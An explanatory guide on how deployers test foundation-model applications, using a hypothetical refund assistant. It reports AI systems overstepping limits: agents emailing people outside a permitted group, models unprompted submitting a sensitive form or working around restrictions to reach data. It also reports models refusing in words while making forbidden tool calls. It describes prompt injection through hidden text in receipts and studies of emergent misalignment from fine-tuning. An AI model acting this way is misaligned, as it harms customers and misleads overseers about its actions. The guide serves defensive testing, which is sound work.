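# How deployers can test foundation models for incidents and vulnerabilities in their own uses

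## What deployers need to find out, and why the supplier's tests do not tell them

A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, on which many organisations build different products. The supplier is the organisation that trains the model or provides access to it, and the deployer is the organisation that puts a product based on the model into use. When one company writes the software and another offers it to customers, "deployer" covers both unless the difference matters. The application, which researchers often call an AI system, is the whole product: the model plus the instructions, documents, filters, tools and human checks around it.

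Suppliers test their models before release and publish some of the results. A deployer has the narrower question of how one particular application fails, given its customers, its documents and the actions it can take.

A hypothetical online retailer runs a refund assistant that handles 20,000 conversations a month. The assistant uses the company's policy documents to answer questions, looks up orders, and can issue refunds of up to $100 without approval.

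### The parts of an application

A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and uploads a receipt. An input filter may screen the message first. Software then searches the retailer's policy documents for relevant-looking passages, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The model receives these passages along with the retailer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far and the text of the receipt. It produces a reply or a tool call, which is a structured request for other software to do something, such as look up the order or pay out $40. An output filter may check the reply before the customer sees it. An employee must approve any refund above $100.

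Any of these parts can fail while the rest work. The search can return last year's policy, the filter can block a legitimate complaint, and the employee can approve requests without reading them. Deployers can therefore use two kinds of test. In an output test, the tester sends inputs to the finished application and judges only its responses and actions. In a component test, the tester checks one part, such as the document search or the output filter.

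### Incidents and vulnerabilities

Suppose the assistant tells a customer that the deadline for returning a coat is later than it really is. The customer posts the coat back too late, the warehouse rejects it, and the customer gets no refund. This is an incident, meaning an event in which the application's behaviour caused or contributed to harm. The harm is the same whether the model misread a correct policy page or correctly read an obsolete one.

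Suppose an attacker could get the assistant to pay a refund by hiding a line of near-invisible text in an uploaded receipt. This is prompt injection, the use of text to make an application follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker can type the text in directly or hide it in material the application reads. Nobody has tried this on the retailer yet, but the weakness is still a vulnerability because it could lead to an incident.

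The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) restricts "vulnerability" to flaws that a malicious actor could exploit. Deployers need the wider sense, because an out-of-date page in the document store can cost customers money with no attacker involved.

Incidents tend to leave traces, such as a complaint or an odd line in the payment log, but a vulnerability that nobody has exploited leaves none. A retailer that waits for complaints will learn about the doctored receipt only after someone has profited from it. The retailer therefore has to check how often the assistant misstates the policy, whether anyone can get a refund they are not owed, and whether the employees who approve larger refunds catch mistakes. Even a low error rate matters at this volume, because one bad answer per thousand conversations is twenty a month.

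### Why model tests do not transfer

The supplier has never seen the retailer's policy documents and may not know that the refund assistant exists. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models are now used in so many sectors that developers struggle to track all the uses, which makes comprehensive testing before release very difficult. The report calls the result an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance on pre-release tests does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world.

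That gap is easiest to see in the consequences of an error. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (July 2026) contrasts a general-purpose model that invents a historical fact with a customer-service chatbot that invents a refund policy. A benchmark (a standard set of test questions that yields a score) could count each as one wrong answer, even though customers act on refund policies. A chatbot with tools can make worse errors. The institute lists processing the wrong refund and claiming to have done something that never happened.

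Between January and April 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, reviewed the literature on evaluating foundation models and interviewed 16 experts from model companies, testing firms, universities and civil society. Its report, *Under the radar?* (2024), concluded that evaluations were useful for exploring a model but could not on their own establish that the model, or anything built on it, was safe in real conditions. Many interviewees found it hard to say what a test result meant for an actual deployment. Small changes to an application could change its behaviour unpredictably, and further training by a downstream user could override the model's safety features. One academic who develops evaluations thought deployers in high-stakes settings should run their own unless there was already one that was predictive for their use, "but there often isn't".

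That was the opinion of only sixteen experts, from the days of GPT-4 and Claude 3. Later experiments tested the point more directly.

Most safety evaluations, as *Safe for Whom?* (2025) observes, give a model isolated prompts and look at the responses, without considering the interface, the setting or how people use the product. The retailer's model always gets the whole bundle, and the instructions in it can decide the outcome. Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, simulated a small Hong Kong asset manager whose AI agent had to email quarterly updates to clients, while messages from a manager kept pressing it to reach more people. In some runs the instructions specified which clients the agent could contact, and in others they said only that it "helps the team with client communications and quarterly reporting". The model, the data and the pressure were the same in both cases.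 The agent contacted people outside the permitted group in 13 of 15 runs with the vague instructions, against 4 of 15 with the explicit ones. In the worst run it emailed 220 people, when 14 were eligible.

The comparison had only fifteen runs on each side and used a single model, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but chance would rarely produce a gap that wide. Which rule the agent broke also varied with the firm's records. With one set of contacts it ignored the investor classification, and with another it ignored the need for marketing consent. No test of the model alone could have predicted that. The retailer's equivalent would be an instruction to "help customers with refunds" that leaves out the return rules because everyone in the office already knows them.

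Even the route to the model makes a difference. Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, put 401 benchmark questions on safety and social bias to the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.3 Instant, through the ChatGPT website and through the programming interface that developers use. These are the scores on SafetyBench, one of the two benchmarks:

| | Programming interface | ChatGPT website |
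|---|---|---|
| Without web search | 88.5% | 85.9% |
| With web search | 80.6% | 84.4% |

A deployer could probably tolerate differences of a few points. The reversal is a bigger problem, because a deployer who picked the better set-up from the top row would have had the worse one once search was turned on. Asking the same question three times also produced inconsistent answers for up to 21% of questions, depending on the condition.

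Documents can create failures or hide them. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested five small open models on 346 harmful questions under four conditions: with no documents, with documents that included the answer, with documents on the same topic but without the answer, and with random harmless documents. Qwen was the third safest of the five without documents, but the least safe when given documents on the topic, whether or not they held the answer.

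All five models gave their safest results with the random documents. Indira Saravanan and Fraser do not count this as real safety, because failing to find an answer is different from refusing to give it. If a retailer's document search breaks during testing, the assistant will keep replying that it cannot find the information, and the retailer could mistake this for caution until somebody repairs the search.

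Tools matter most for the refund assistant, because they move money. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six leading models simulated workplace tools and found that every one of them sometimes refused a request in words while making the forbidden tool call anyway. The wording of the instructions again made a large difference. In the tests of *RAIL Guard* (2026), GPT-5.3 did better than GPT-5.2 on the safety of its text, failing in 9.4% of cases against 17.0%, but carried out unsafe tool calls about twice as often, at 16.8% against 8.0%. A retailer that looked only at the text scores would have upgraded to the model with the worse record on actions. (These percentages do not transfer to a refund assistant either. Its rate could be higher or lower.)

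### Where deployers still depend on the supplier

Some dangers are the same in every use of a model. Detailed help with a biological weapon is just as dangerous from a refund assistant as from a homework tutor, so it makes little sense for every deployer to test for it separately. Most could not do so competently, and some would not have permission. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left commercial models out of their study because asking the harmful questions would have violated the suppliers' terms of service. The Ada Lovelace Institute, despite its doubts, also held that important safety work has to be done at the model level.

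Model tests have some predictive value. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025) found that retrieval made models produce new unsafe outputs but mostly preserved their safety ranking, so the model that is safest without documents would probably also be safest with them. The results of Indira Saravanan and Fraser partly agree: the two safest models kept their ranks, but Qwen did not. Supplier results look like a reasonable basis for deciding which models to try, but a poor one for deciding whether to release the application.

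The harder objection is that many deployers lack the means to do better. Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, write that many organisations adopting AI have no dedicated evaluation capability and use whatever tools are available, which rarely suit their questions. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (2025) reports that those who license a model often have little more than the provider's documentation and public benchmarks to judge it by. The firm in Voroshilov's simulation, meant to be typical of its sector, has 38 staff, a compliance consultant for two days a month and nobody in charge of security, so it is not going to assemble a team of professional attackers.

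But some of the work that only the deployer can do is fairly cheap. The retailer's staff know the refund policy and need no AI expertise to notice a wrong deadline. The Singapore AI Safety Institute recommends that evaluators short of people and money start with a small, focused sample of test cases, which can reveal early problems before anyone pays for more.

### Central testing bodies and the order of the work

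Deployers can get outside help from a central testing body, a public or publicly backed institution that develops AI tests, runs them, or helps others run them. The best-known examples are the national AI safety institutes, which began with Britain's in 2023. In Frazier, Knight and Patja's *Christina Knight on AI Safety Institutes and Testing Frontier AI Models* (2025), a podcast interview, Knight, a former senior policy adviser at the US institute, described such a body as a "government backed scientific office" and counted ten of them or close equivalents, of which only the European Union's AI Office was a regulator. The US institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release, focusing on severe dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks. Knight nonetheless wanted people to stop treating tests of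 foundation models as a guarantee of safety downstream. Singapore's institute works closer to deployers, and its July 2026 guidance on testing applications adapts a Starter Kit from the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority.

For the deployer, the work runs roughly in this order, though later steps often send people back to earlier ones:

1. Ask the supplier what it tested, on which version of the model, and what it found.
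2. Choose which failures to test for, given how likely and how costly each would be in this application.
3. Build a test set, which is a fixed collection of inputs with reference answers or criteria for judging the responses. Choose the grader: the person, rule or model that decides whether a response passes.
4. Before running the tests, fix the pass mark, meaning the result the application must reach for release. Name the hard gates as well. These are failures so serious that one confirmed case blocks release until the deployer has fixed the problem and retested.
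5. Attack the application. Red teaming means probing it interactively to find failures that a fixed test set would miss, and for the refund assistant it would include doctored receipts.
6. Test with the people who will use it, both the customers and the employees who approve the larger refunds.
7. Monitor the application after release, and retest when the model, the instructions, the documents or the tools change.
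8. Investigate incidents and vulnerabilities, report them to those who need to know, and add each one to the test set.

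## What to ask of the supplier before testing

Suppose the retailer is considering Claude Haiku 5.5 for its refund assistant. Anthropic released this small, cheap model on October 7, 2026, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026) lists live customer support among the jobs that suit it. Before writing its own tests, the retailer should find out what Anthropic has already measured. The main source is the system card, in which a supplier describes a model and the safety tests it ran before release.

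### Reading a system card line by line

The figures below come from Anthropic's (2026) summary of the Haiku 5.5 card, published in its Transparency Hub, and from Pogorelec's (2026) account of the card, *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*.

| Result for Haiku 5.5 | What the retailer can do with it |
|---|---|
| Could significantly help someone make a known chemical or biological weapon, so Anthropic adds automated filters | Reuse. Ask whether the filters also run when a cloud reseller provides the model. |
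| Gave a harmless response to 99.71% of harmful requests | Reuse for comparing models. Spot-check with the retailer's own instructions. |
| Wrongly refused 0.82% of harmless requests | Retest with real complaints. Anthropic's harmless requests were about sensitive subjects such as weapons and surveillance. |
| Hidden instructions succeeded within 15 attempts in 4.0% of tool-use tests | Retest with doctored receipts and the refund tool. |
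| Refused 84.3% of harmful coding requests and 82.6% of harmful computer-use tasks | Set aside. The assistant neither writes code nor operates a computer. |
| Handled 99% of long conversations about elections appropriately | Set aside, unless customers start asking a refund assistant how to vote. |

The card leaves out the failures the retailer cares about most, such as a misstated return deadline or an unjustified refund.

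The 4.0% figure for hidden instructions comes from a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with the British and US government testing institutes. It is the chance that an attacker succeeds within fifteen attempts, but someone trying to get $100 they aren't owed can upload more than fifteen receipts. The result also depends heavily on the attack. When the model operated a computer through its screen, attackers on this benchmark succeeded within fifteen attempts 24.4% of the time. In a separate test, an automated attacker trained against earlier Claude models succeeded in fewer than one in 1,000 attempts at computer-use tasks. These two rates differ partly because one covers fifteen attempts and the other covers one, but the scenarios and attackers also differed.

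Still, the numbers are good enough to choose a model to try. Across the whole Gray Swan benchmark, the attackers' success rate within fifteen attempts fell from 83.2% for Haiku 4.5 to 7.1% for Haiku 5.5, so a retailer still using the older model has a good reason to switch before testing. The rate for the much more expensive Claude Opus 5.5 was 1.0%.

### Which configuration the supplier tested

For some behaviours, Anthropic reports results both for its programming interface (API) with no added instructions and for claude.ai, its chat product, with Anthropic's standing instructions. The refund assistant matches neither set-up, because it uses the API with instructions the retailer wrote.

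The instructions a model is given can change its ranking against other models as well as its score. Anthropic measured how often two versions of its Sonnet model acknowledged other points of view when answering political requests. Through the API, the newer Sonnet 5.5 did so less often than Sonnet 5 (41.4% against 45.7%), but on claude.ai, where the instructions ask for even-handedness, it did so more often (60.2% against 52.9%).

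The 99.71% in the table came from tests that used a near-final version of the claude.ai instructions, which the retailer will not have. But Pogorelec notes that the tests left out extra protections that Anthropic runs in production, such as real-time monitoring, so the true rate for an API customer could be better or worse. Anthropic advises developers who use the API to add their own safeguards.

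A deployer should ask which version of a model the supplier tested. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) generally treats results for GPT-5.5 as strong proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model set to use more computation, though OpenAI tested Pro separately where it thought the difference could matter. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 covers two products that share a model but have different safeguards, and each section specifies which of them Anthropic tested. Anthropic ran most of those evaluations in-house. That does not make them wrong, but a deployer should know which results come from the company selling the model.

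The Fable card states that output quality varies by language, but the Transparency Hub's summary for Haiku 5.5 does not break its results down by language. If a fifth of the retailer's customers write in Spanish, the retailer needs Spanish results for harmful requests, wrongful refusals and hidden instructions, either from the supplier or from its own tests.

Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

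### Known failures, versions and logs

A deployer who reads only the card will miss some of what the supplier knows. Two days after releasing Haiku 5.5, Anthropic published a separate report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), on things that Claude models had done unprompted. The cases included submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact, but a model submitting a form it should have left alone is worryingly similar to an assistant issuing a refund it should have passed to an employee.

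Suppliers also revise their cards after publication. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, dated June 9, had a list of corrections by June 11. One concerned the effort level (a setting for how much the model thinks before answering) at which the model had done best on a benchmark. The retailer should record which edition it relied on and ask the supplier to tell it about later ones.

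The next thing to ask about is the model version. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5*, the documentation page for developers, gives the exact model identifier and Anthropic's commitment not to retire the model before October 7, 2027. Two details on the page affect testing. The default effort level is medium, so results at another level apply to a different set-up. The interface also rejects any non-default value for temperature, the setting that controls randomness in a model's output. Testers often set temperature to zero to make answers more repeatable, but the retailer cannot do that here and will have to ask the same question several times.

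Access to a model can end before its retirement date. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* reports that access to both models stopped on June 12, 2026, three days after the date on their system card, because of a US government export-control directive. A retailer with no tested fallback would have had to either switch off its assistant or run it on a model it had never checked.

The retailer needs logs because somebody will eventually dispute an answer. To reconstruct the conversation, it needs the customer's messages, the passages the search returned, the instructions in force that day, the tool calls and the exact model version. Its own software can record most of this, but only the supplier can confirm which model version produced the answer, whether one of the supplier's filters intervened, and how long the supplier keeps its own copy of the conversation. The retailer should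 also ask who at the supplier can read those copies, since they will contain customers' addresses and orders.

### Changes that void the supplier's results

A supplier's test result applies only to one version of the model at particular settings. It does not apply to a new version, even one with nearly the same name. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* warns developers that the model behaves differently from earlier ones, and gives advice on approval rules and on instructions written for older models. The refund assistant depends on an approval rule, so the deployer would need to retest it with an upgrade like this before release.

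New instructions, documents or tools invalidate only some of the earlier test results. Adding a returns policy to the document store hardly changes how much information about nerve agents the model can provide, but it could affect how often the assistant refuses legitimate complaints. The retailer has to go through the results it relies on and decide which ones the change could plausibly affect.

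Fine-tuning is the most drastic change a deployer is likely to make. It means training the model further on the deployer's own data, such as old customer-service transcripts that teach an assistant the company's tone. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration that this can weaken a model's safeguards. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2, then gave each model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 grade the answers. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 1.8% to 88.8%.

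Few retailers will train their assistant on harmful examples, so a second experiment matters more to them. In it, fine-tuning the same models on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, still raised the harmful-answer rate from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a newer model, GPT-4o, on 6,000 coding tasks in which the answers contained security holes that the user was not told about. Afterwards the model gave malicious or alarming answers to questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It did so about 20% of the time on eight questions chosen to bring out the effect and far less often on a broader set, while the original model almost never did. The effect disappeared when the training requests said that the insecure code was for a security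 class, so the insecure code alone could not explain it.

Suppliers have replaced all of these models, and the rates will not apply to a 2026 model, but the direction of the effect is enough to act on. A deployer that fine-tunes should not rely on the supplier's safety results until it has rerun the tests, including those on weapons and self-harm whose results it could otherwise have reused. For the refund assistant, it would probably be cheaper not to fine-tune. Document search handles changing return policies better than retraining does, and instructions can set the tone.

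### What EU law obliges suppliers to hand over

In the European Union, deployers can claim some of this information by law. Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers of general-purpose models to document them for companies that build the models into their own systems. The documentation must give those companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. Annex XII sets the minimum:

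- the tasks the model is meant for, and the kinds of system it can go into
- the acceptable use policy and the licence
- the release date, the means of distribution and the relevant software versions
- the architecture and number of parameters
- the formats and maximum size of inputs and outputs
- the technical means needed for integration, such as instructions for use
- the type and origin of the training data, and how the supplier curated it

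The list of information that suppliers must provide under the Act does not mention safety test results. A deployer can argue that these results are needed to understand a model's limitations, but the duty also lets suppliers protect trade secrets, so it is safer to require the results in the contract than to rely on that argument. Suppliers of free and open-source models are exempt from this duty unless their model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk.

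The supplier must give the documentation to whoever built the application, which may be the retailer itself. If the retailer instead bought a finished assistant from a software company, it has to get the documentation from that company.

A deployer that modifies a model can become a model provider itself and take on a provider's duties. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the threshold for a modification at one third of the computing power used to train the original model. Fine-tuning on a few thousand transcripts uses far less. If a deployer does exceed the threshold, its duties as a provider cover only the modification.

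The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, postponed the rules for high-risk systems but left the suppliers' information duties in place.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | Information duties for newly released general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties with fines. Chatbots must make clear to people that they are dealing with AI. |
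| August 2, 2027 | Information duties for models released before August 2025 |
| December 2, 2027 | Rules for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring (originally August 2, 2026) |
| August 2, 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products under EU safety law (originally August 2, 2027) |

A refund assistant is not on the high-risk list, so the postponement makes little difference to the retailer.

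### Permission to attack the application

The retailer wants to upload receipts with hidden commands, and its contract may forbid that. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 prohibits deliberately bypassing a model's guardrails to obtain harmful outputs, unless this was authorised beforehand, and lists prompt injection as an example. OpenAI's terms of use prohibit bypassing its safety mitigations. Google's prohibited use policy of December 2024 bars users from bypassing safety filters, but allows for exceptions for scientific or educational reasons, or where the public benefit outweighs the harm.

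The retailer should ask before testing whether a fake refund to a test account counts as a harmful output. It probably does not, but if it does, the supplier could suspend the retailer's account, which would also stop the live assistant if it runs on the same account. The model's safeguards may also block some tests. According to Pogorelec, Haiku 5.5's safeguards block penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a computer system), though security professionals can apply to Anthropic for looser restrictions.

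Suppliers have decent reasons for all this, because a thief and a tester can send exactly the same text, and anyone can claim to have permission. Suppliers cannot rely on the model to tell the two apart. In Anthropic's tests, for example, the model behind Fable 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 did. Anthropic also acknowledges that its filters for Fable 5.1 will block some harmless work, which it accepts because the model is so capable at cyberattacks.

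*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argues that the threat of lawsuits and account suspensions discourages independent research, and that suppliers who run their own access programmes can choose their critics. It asks suppliers to commit not to sue people, or close their accounts, for testing in good faith and responsibly disclosing what they find. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal computer-crime law, but a supplier can still sue or close an account.

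The case for suppliers permitting testing is strongest for outside researchers, who have no contract to negotiate. It also holds for a small retailer that accepted standard terms. Testing one's own application with invented customers and no real money poses little danger to the supplier, so there is little reason to refuse permission. A larger deployer should get permission in writing.

### Questions to put in the contract

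1. Which model version, settings, instructions and safeguards did each safety test use, and who ran it?
2. What are the results by type of risk and by language?
3. Which failures does the supplier know about, and how soon will it tell us about new ones, including incidents at other customers?
4. Can we stay on a fixed version, and how much notice will we get before it changes or retires?
5. What happens if access stops without notice?
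6. What can we log, will we see when a supplier's filter intervenes, and how long does the supplier keep our data?
7. May we, or testers we hire, attack our own application? Which methods are off limits, and whom do we call if an automated system suspends the account?
8. If we fine-tune the model, which safeguards still apply, and will the supplier rerun its safety tests or let us run them?

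## Choosing which failures to test for

Once the supplier has answered its questions, the retailer has to decide which tests to run itself. According to *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*, published lists of AI risks range from ten entries to thousands and give little help in deciding which entries matter for a particular use. A small company that tried to test for all of them would run out of money before it had tested anything related to refunds.

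### Starting from a framework or from fears

The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes two ways to shorten the list of failures to test for. A deployer can take a published framework, rate each risk for its own use and drop those that don't apply. Or it can start with what it and the people affected fear most, and consult frameworks afterwards.

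Deployers tried both in the 2025 Global AI Assurance Pilot. The pilot matched 17 deployers with 16 specialist testing firms, according to *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, a report by AI Verify Foundation, one of the organisers.

Standard Chartered, a bank, used a framework to decide what to test in its tool for drafting emails to wealth-management clients. It worked with the consultancy PwC to match the pilot's nine risk categories to the ones the bank already used. According to AI Verify Foundation's *StanChart X PwC Solutions* (2025), they picked two categories, internal compliance and reputation, and broke these down into six things to test, such as the accuracy of the drafts. Because they started from a list, a manager can later see which risks, such as discrimination, were on it but not tested.

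But a thorough ranking of risks is not much use if the testers then ignore it. Ultra mAInds sells software that searches and translates company documents. A risk firm rated the software's risks in six categories and found the legal ones most pronounced, including those around contracts and confidential data. The pilot then tested translation accuracy and harmful content. AI Verify Foundation's *Ultra mAinds x AIQURIS x AIDX* (2025) explains that the pilot had a limited scope and that translation was a selling point of the product. Some legal risks also call for better contracts rather than tests.

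Fourtitude, which makes a customer-service chatbot for utilities and public agencies in Malaysia, based its tests on the failures it feared, mainly that a model trained overseas would not know the local laws and customs around race and religion. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Fourtitude.ai x AIDX* (2025), Fourtitude wrote 68 prompts on such subjects, and its tester turned them into 680 attacks. A general framework would be unlikely to have produced those prompts. Fourtitude had also named accuracy and friendliness as priorities, but the pilot tested neither, even though a chatbot that answers questions about bills probably makes billing errors more often than it offends people's religious beliefs.

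A deployer's concerns can also lose detail when testers turn them into tests. Changi Airport in Singapore was worried about user safety, public trust and its reputation. One testing firm turned these worries into six categories, including hate, violence and illegal activities, which would suit almost any public chatbot. A second firm used simulated travellers to look for more specific failures, such as refusing questions the chatbot should have answered.

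The AI Verify Foundation concluded that starting from a framework is more reassuring where regulatory compliance is a key concern, while starting from fears is often faster, but the deployer may have to justify its choices later. That seems right, but it rests on the participants' experience, since nobody ran both methods on the same application and counted the failures each one missed.

It makes sense for most deployers to start with the failures they fear, then use a framework to find any they missed. In a later round, reported in AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance*, Fourtitude used a similar mixture. It tested a customer-service chatbot for four standard risks and for sensitivities about religion, race, politics and royalty.

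### The Starter Kit's five risks

IMDA's list is short enough for a retailer to go through in a meeting:

- **Hallucination and inaccuracy:** the assistant states a return deadline that is not in the policy.
- **Bias in decision making:** it turns away more valid claims from customers who write in Spanish.
- **Undesirable content:** it insults an angry customer, or says something else that company policy forbids.
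- **Data leakage:** it gives one customer another customer's address.
- **Vulnerability to adversarial prompts:** it pays a refund because hidden text in a receipt told it to.

IMDA wrote the kit for applications that generate text and left agents for later editions. This is a serious gap for the retailer, because refunding the wrong order, with no attacker involved, doesn't fit neatly under any of the five. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's adaptation adds unauthorised actions, and tools that break or return garbled results. If the order lookup fails, for example, the assistant might guess. The AI Verify Foundation's checklist for a follow-up programme also includes a lack of human recourse, which here would mean that a customer with a valid claim cannot reach a person.

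IMDA suggests deciding which risks matter by listing what people will use the application for, checking the five risks against each use, and asking whether a failure would be serious. CREX, a startup that estimates hotels' carbon emissions from bills and invoices, did this and made wrong figures its top concern. It also worried about people manipulating the system into reporting zero emissions, and about leaks of clients' data.

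For a finer rating, IMDA lists factors that affect how bad a failure would be and how likely it is:

| Factor | Refund assistant |
|---|---|
| **Severity** | |
| Stakes of the field | Mostly money, but some returned products are dangerous |
| Who is affected | Customers, some of them elderly or short of money |
| Internal or public | Public |
| Connected systems | Order records and payments |
| **Likelihood** | |
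| Human oversight | None for refunds up to $100 |
| Volume | 20,000 conversations a month, too many for anyone to read |
| Supplier's own tests | Useful for weapons and similar content, silent on refunds |
| Fine-tuning | None, so it has not weakened the model's safeguards |
| Open-ended input | Free text and uploaded files |
| Complexity | Usually low, but higher for part-refunds on discounted bundles |

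IMDA recommends a small set of tests even for risks rated low. The retailer might write twenty rude messages and check that the assistant stays polite.

### Describing the deployment before rating it

These ratings depend on the retailer knowing what it has built. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, describe a deployment as six things, written S = (M, C, D, T, A, H):

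- M is the model.
- C is the context pipeline, which assembles everything the model reads, such as the instructions and the search results.
- D is the data the application can reach, here the policies and orders.
- T is the tools, here order lookup and payment.
- A is the authority the deployer has delegated, here refunds of up to $100.
- H is human oversight and the arrangements for responding to incidents.

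If the retailer raised the limit to $1,000, only A would change, but a successful attack could cost ten times as much. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang argue, based on their reading of the literature rather than on measurements, that tools and authority often predict risk better than model size does. They see the most urgent risks where an application combines untrusted content, private data and the power to act, as the refund assistant does.

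They also write risk as R = f(E, F, I, D, O), where E is exposure, F is how feasible an attack is, I is impact, D is now the maturity of the defences, and O is how well the organisation can reconstruct events afterwards. They do not define f, so the retailer can use the formula as a checklist but cannot calculate risk with it.

The six-part description also shows a weakness in IMDA's example of a medical chatbot, where IMDA suggests that attacks could matter less because only staff use it. An innocent employee can open a PDF or an email that contains a hidden instruction. Some testers in the pilot also attacked internal applications because a malicious insider could have done significant harm. It is safer to ask who can write the text that the model reads than who can log in.

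*Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*, by four IBM researchers, presents a design for turning such descriptions into questionnaires. The design has four requirements: look for risks in every part of the system, determine which risks matter based on the use, match each risk to the stage at which somebody can identify it, and ask questions that people who know little about AI risks can understand.

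The researchers asked a panel of five specialists when each of five risks, including hallucination and prompt injection, might apply. The panel came up with fourteen conditions, which the researchers rewrote as questions in three questionnaires. The project owner answers one when defining the use. Data scientists answer another when the organisation acquires the model, and the third when they deploy it.

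The paper's example is a question-answering assistant in a tourist attraction's visitor centre. Visitors can type anything and see the response, and some may be malicious, so the questionnaire flags prompt injection. If the supplier hasn't documented whether anyone screened the training data for toxic content, the researchers would flag toxic output too, because nothing rules it out. They call the results "potential risks", which people then have to review.

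This is a sensible way to divide the work, but the paper only illustrates the method and doesn't test whether it catches more failures than a simple meeting would. It also leaves out ranking.

Software can also draft the list. *LITMUS* (2026) presents a program that takes a description of a use and produces a risk summary and test data. It achieved an F1 score of 0.91 on 320 samples from a benchmark. F1 combines the share of flagged items that were correct with the share of correct items that the program found. The score measures agreement with the benchmark's labels, not how well the program identifies what goes wrong in this retailer's refunds. The output would be a reasonable first draft for the staff to correct.

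### What incident records and attack catalogues add

Deployers can easily get ideas for tests from other people's failures. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI incidents monitor collect reports of harm involving AI, largely from the news. MITRE ATLAS, run by a US non-profit, catalogues techniques for attacking AI systems, and the security organisation OWASP publishes a top-ten list of risks for applications built on language models.

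The retailer can take a past incident and ask which part of its own application would have to fail for the same thing to happen. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The retailer can similarly test whether its own application misinforms customers about refunds.

Attack catalogues need more adapting to the deployer's own use. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, who checked their survey against ATLAS and the OWASP list, single out the "confused deputy", in which an attacker without authority gets a program that has it to act for them. The doctored receipt works this way. They also describe attackers planting documents for the application to find. The retailer can leave this attack off its test list as long as only its staff can edit the policy documents, but it would have to add it back if the assistant started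 searching customer reviews. A third attack runs up the deployer's bill with very long messages, and a usage limit prevents most of that.

The retailer cannot learn from any of these sources how often a failure happens. Suppose a database held forty reports of chatbots misstating a policy and two of chatbots leaking personal data. To turn those counts into rates, the retailer would need to know how many conversations could have gone wrong in each way, which nobody knows.

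The reports are also a skewed sample. A customer who is told a wrong deadline may never learn that it was wrong, and journalists are more interested in an airline's mistakes than in a small shop's. An entry in an attack catalogue shows only that an attack is possible.

The retailer's own records are better for this purpose because they include the total number of refund requests its staff handled last year and how many of those led to complaints. They still miss the customers who gave up without complaining.

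### Who else to ask

A deployer working alone tends to miss failures that other people could have pointed out. *LAAF* (2026), a proposal for dividing up accountability, argues that no single party has a complete view of an application's risks, because the supplier, the builder, the deployer and the overseers each know different parts. Knowledge is also divided within the retailer. The developers know about tool calls, the warehouse knows which returns it rejects, and the refunds team knows how customers try to get refunds they aren't owed. AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025) draws a similar lesson from Changi Airport, that governance, IT and business teams have to work together closely.

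Published frameworks also miss some risks. Partnership on AI's *Closing the Assurance Divide* (2026) points out that methods for checking AI systems come mainly from advanced economies, so they reflect the risks and norms of those places. Fourtitude, for example, had to supply the Malaysian prompts itself.

The failures the retailer is most likely to overlook are probably those that benefit it. When the assistant rejects a valid claim, the retailer saves money and its accounts show no problem, so someone needs to represent the customers when the retailer chooses what to test.

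Holmes and colleagues propose a process called context specification for involving such people. The team interviews those who will use the system, be responsible for it or be affected by its results, and combines their answers with documents and logs. It then defines each concern precisely enough to observe. In the paper's example, a rail operator wants AI software to rank job applicants. Busy recruiters may default to the first names they see, so the software could influence hiring just by putting some applications at the top, and a test of the scores alone would miss this effect.

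A customer of the retailer might complain that the old chatbot kept sending them back to where they started. The retailer can turn that concern into a defined failure, "turns away a valid claim", and then measure the share of valid claims that end with neither a refund nor a transfer to an employee. Holmes and colleagues think language models can help summarise documents and suggest topics, but that people usually have to supply unwritten knowledge, such as workarounds and time pressure.

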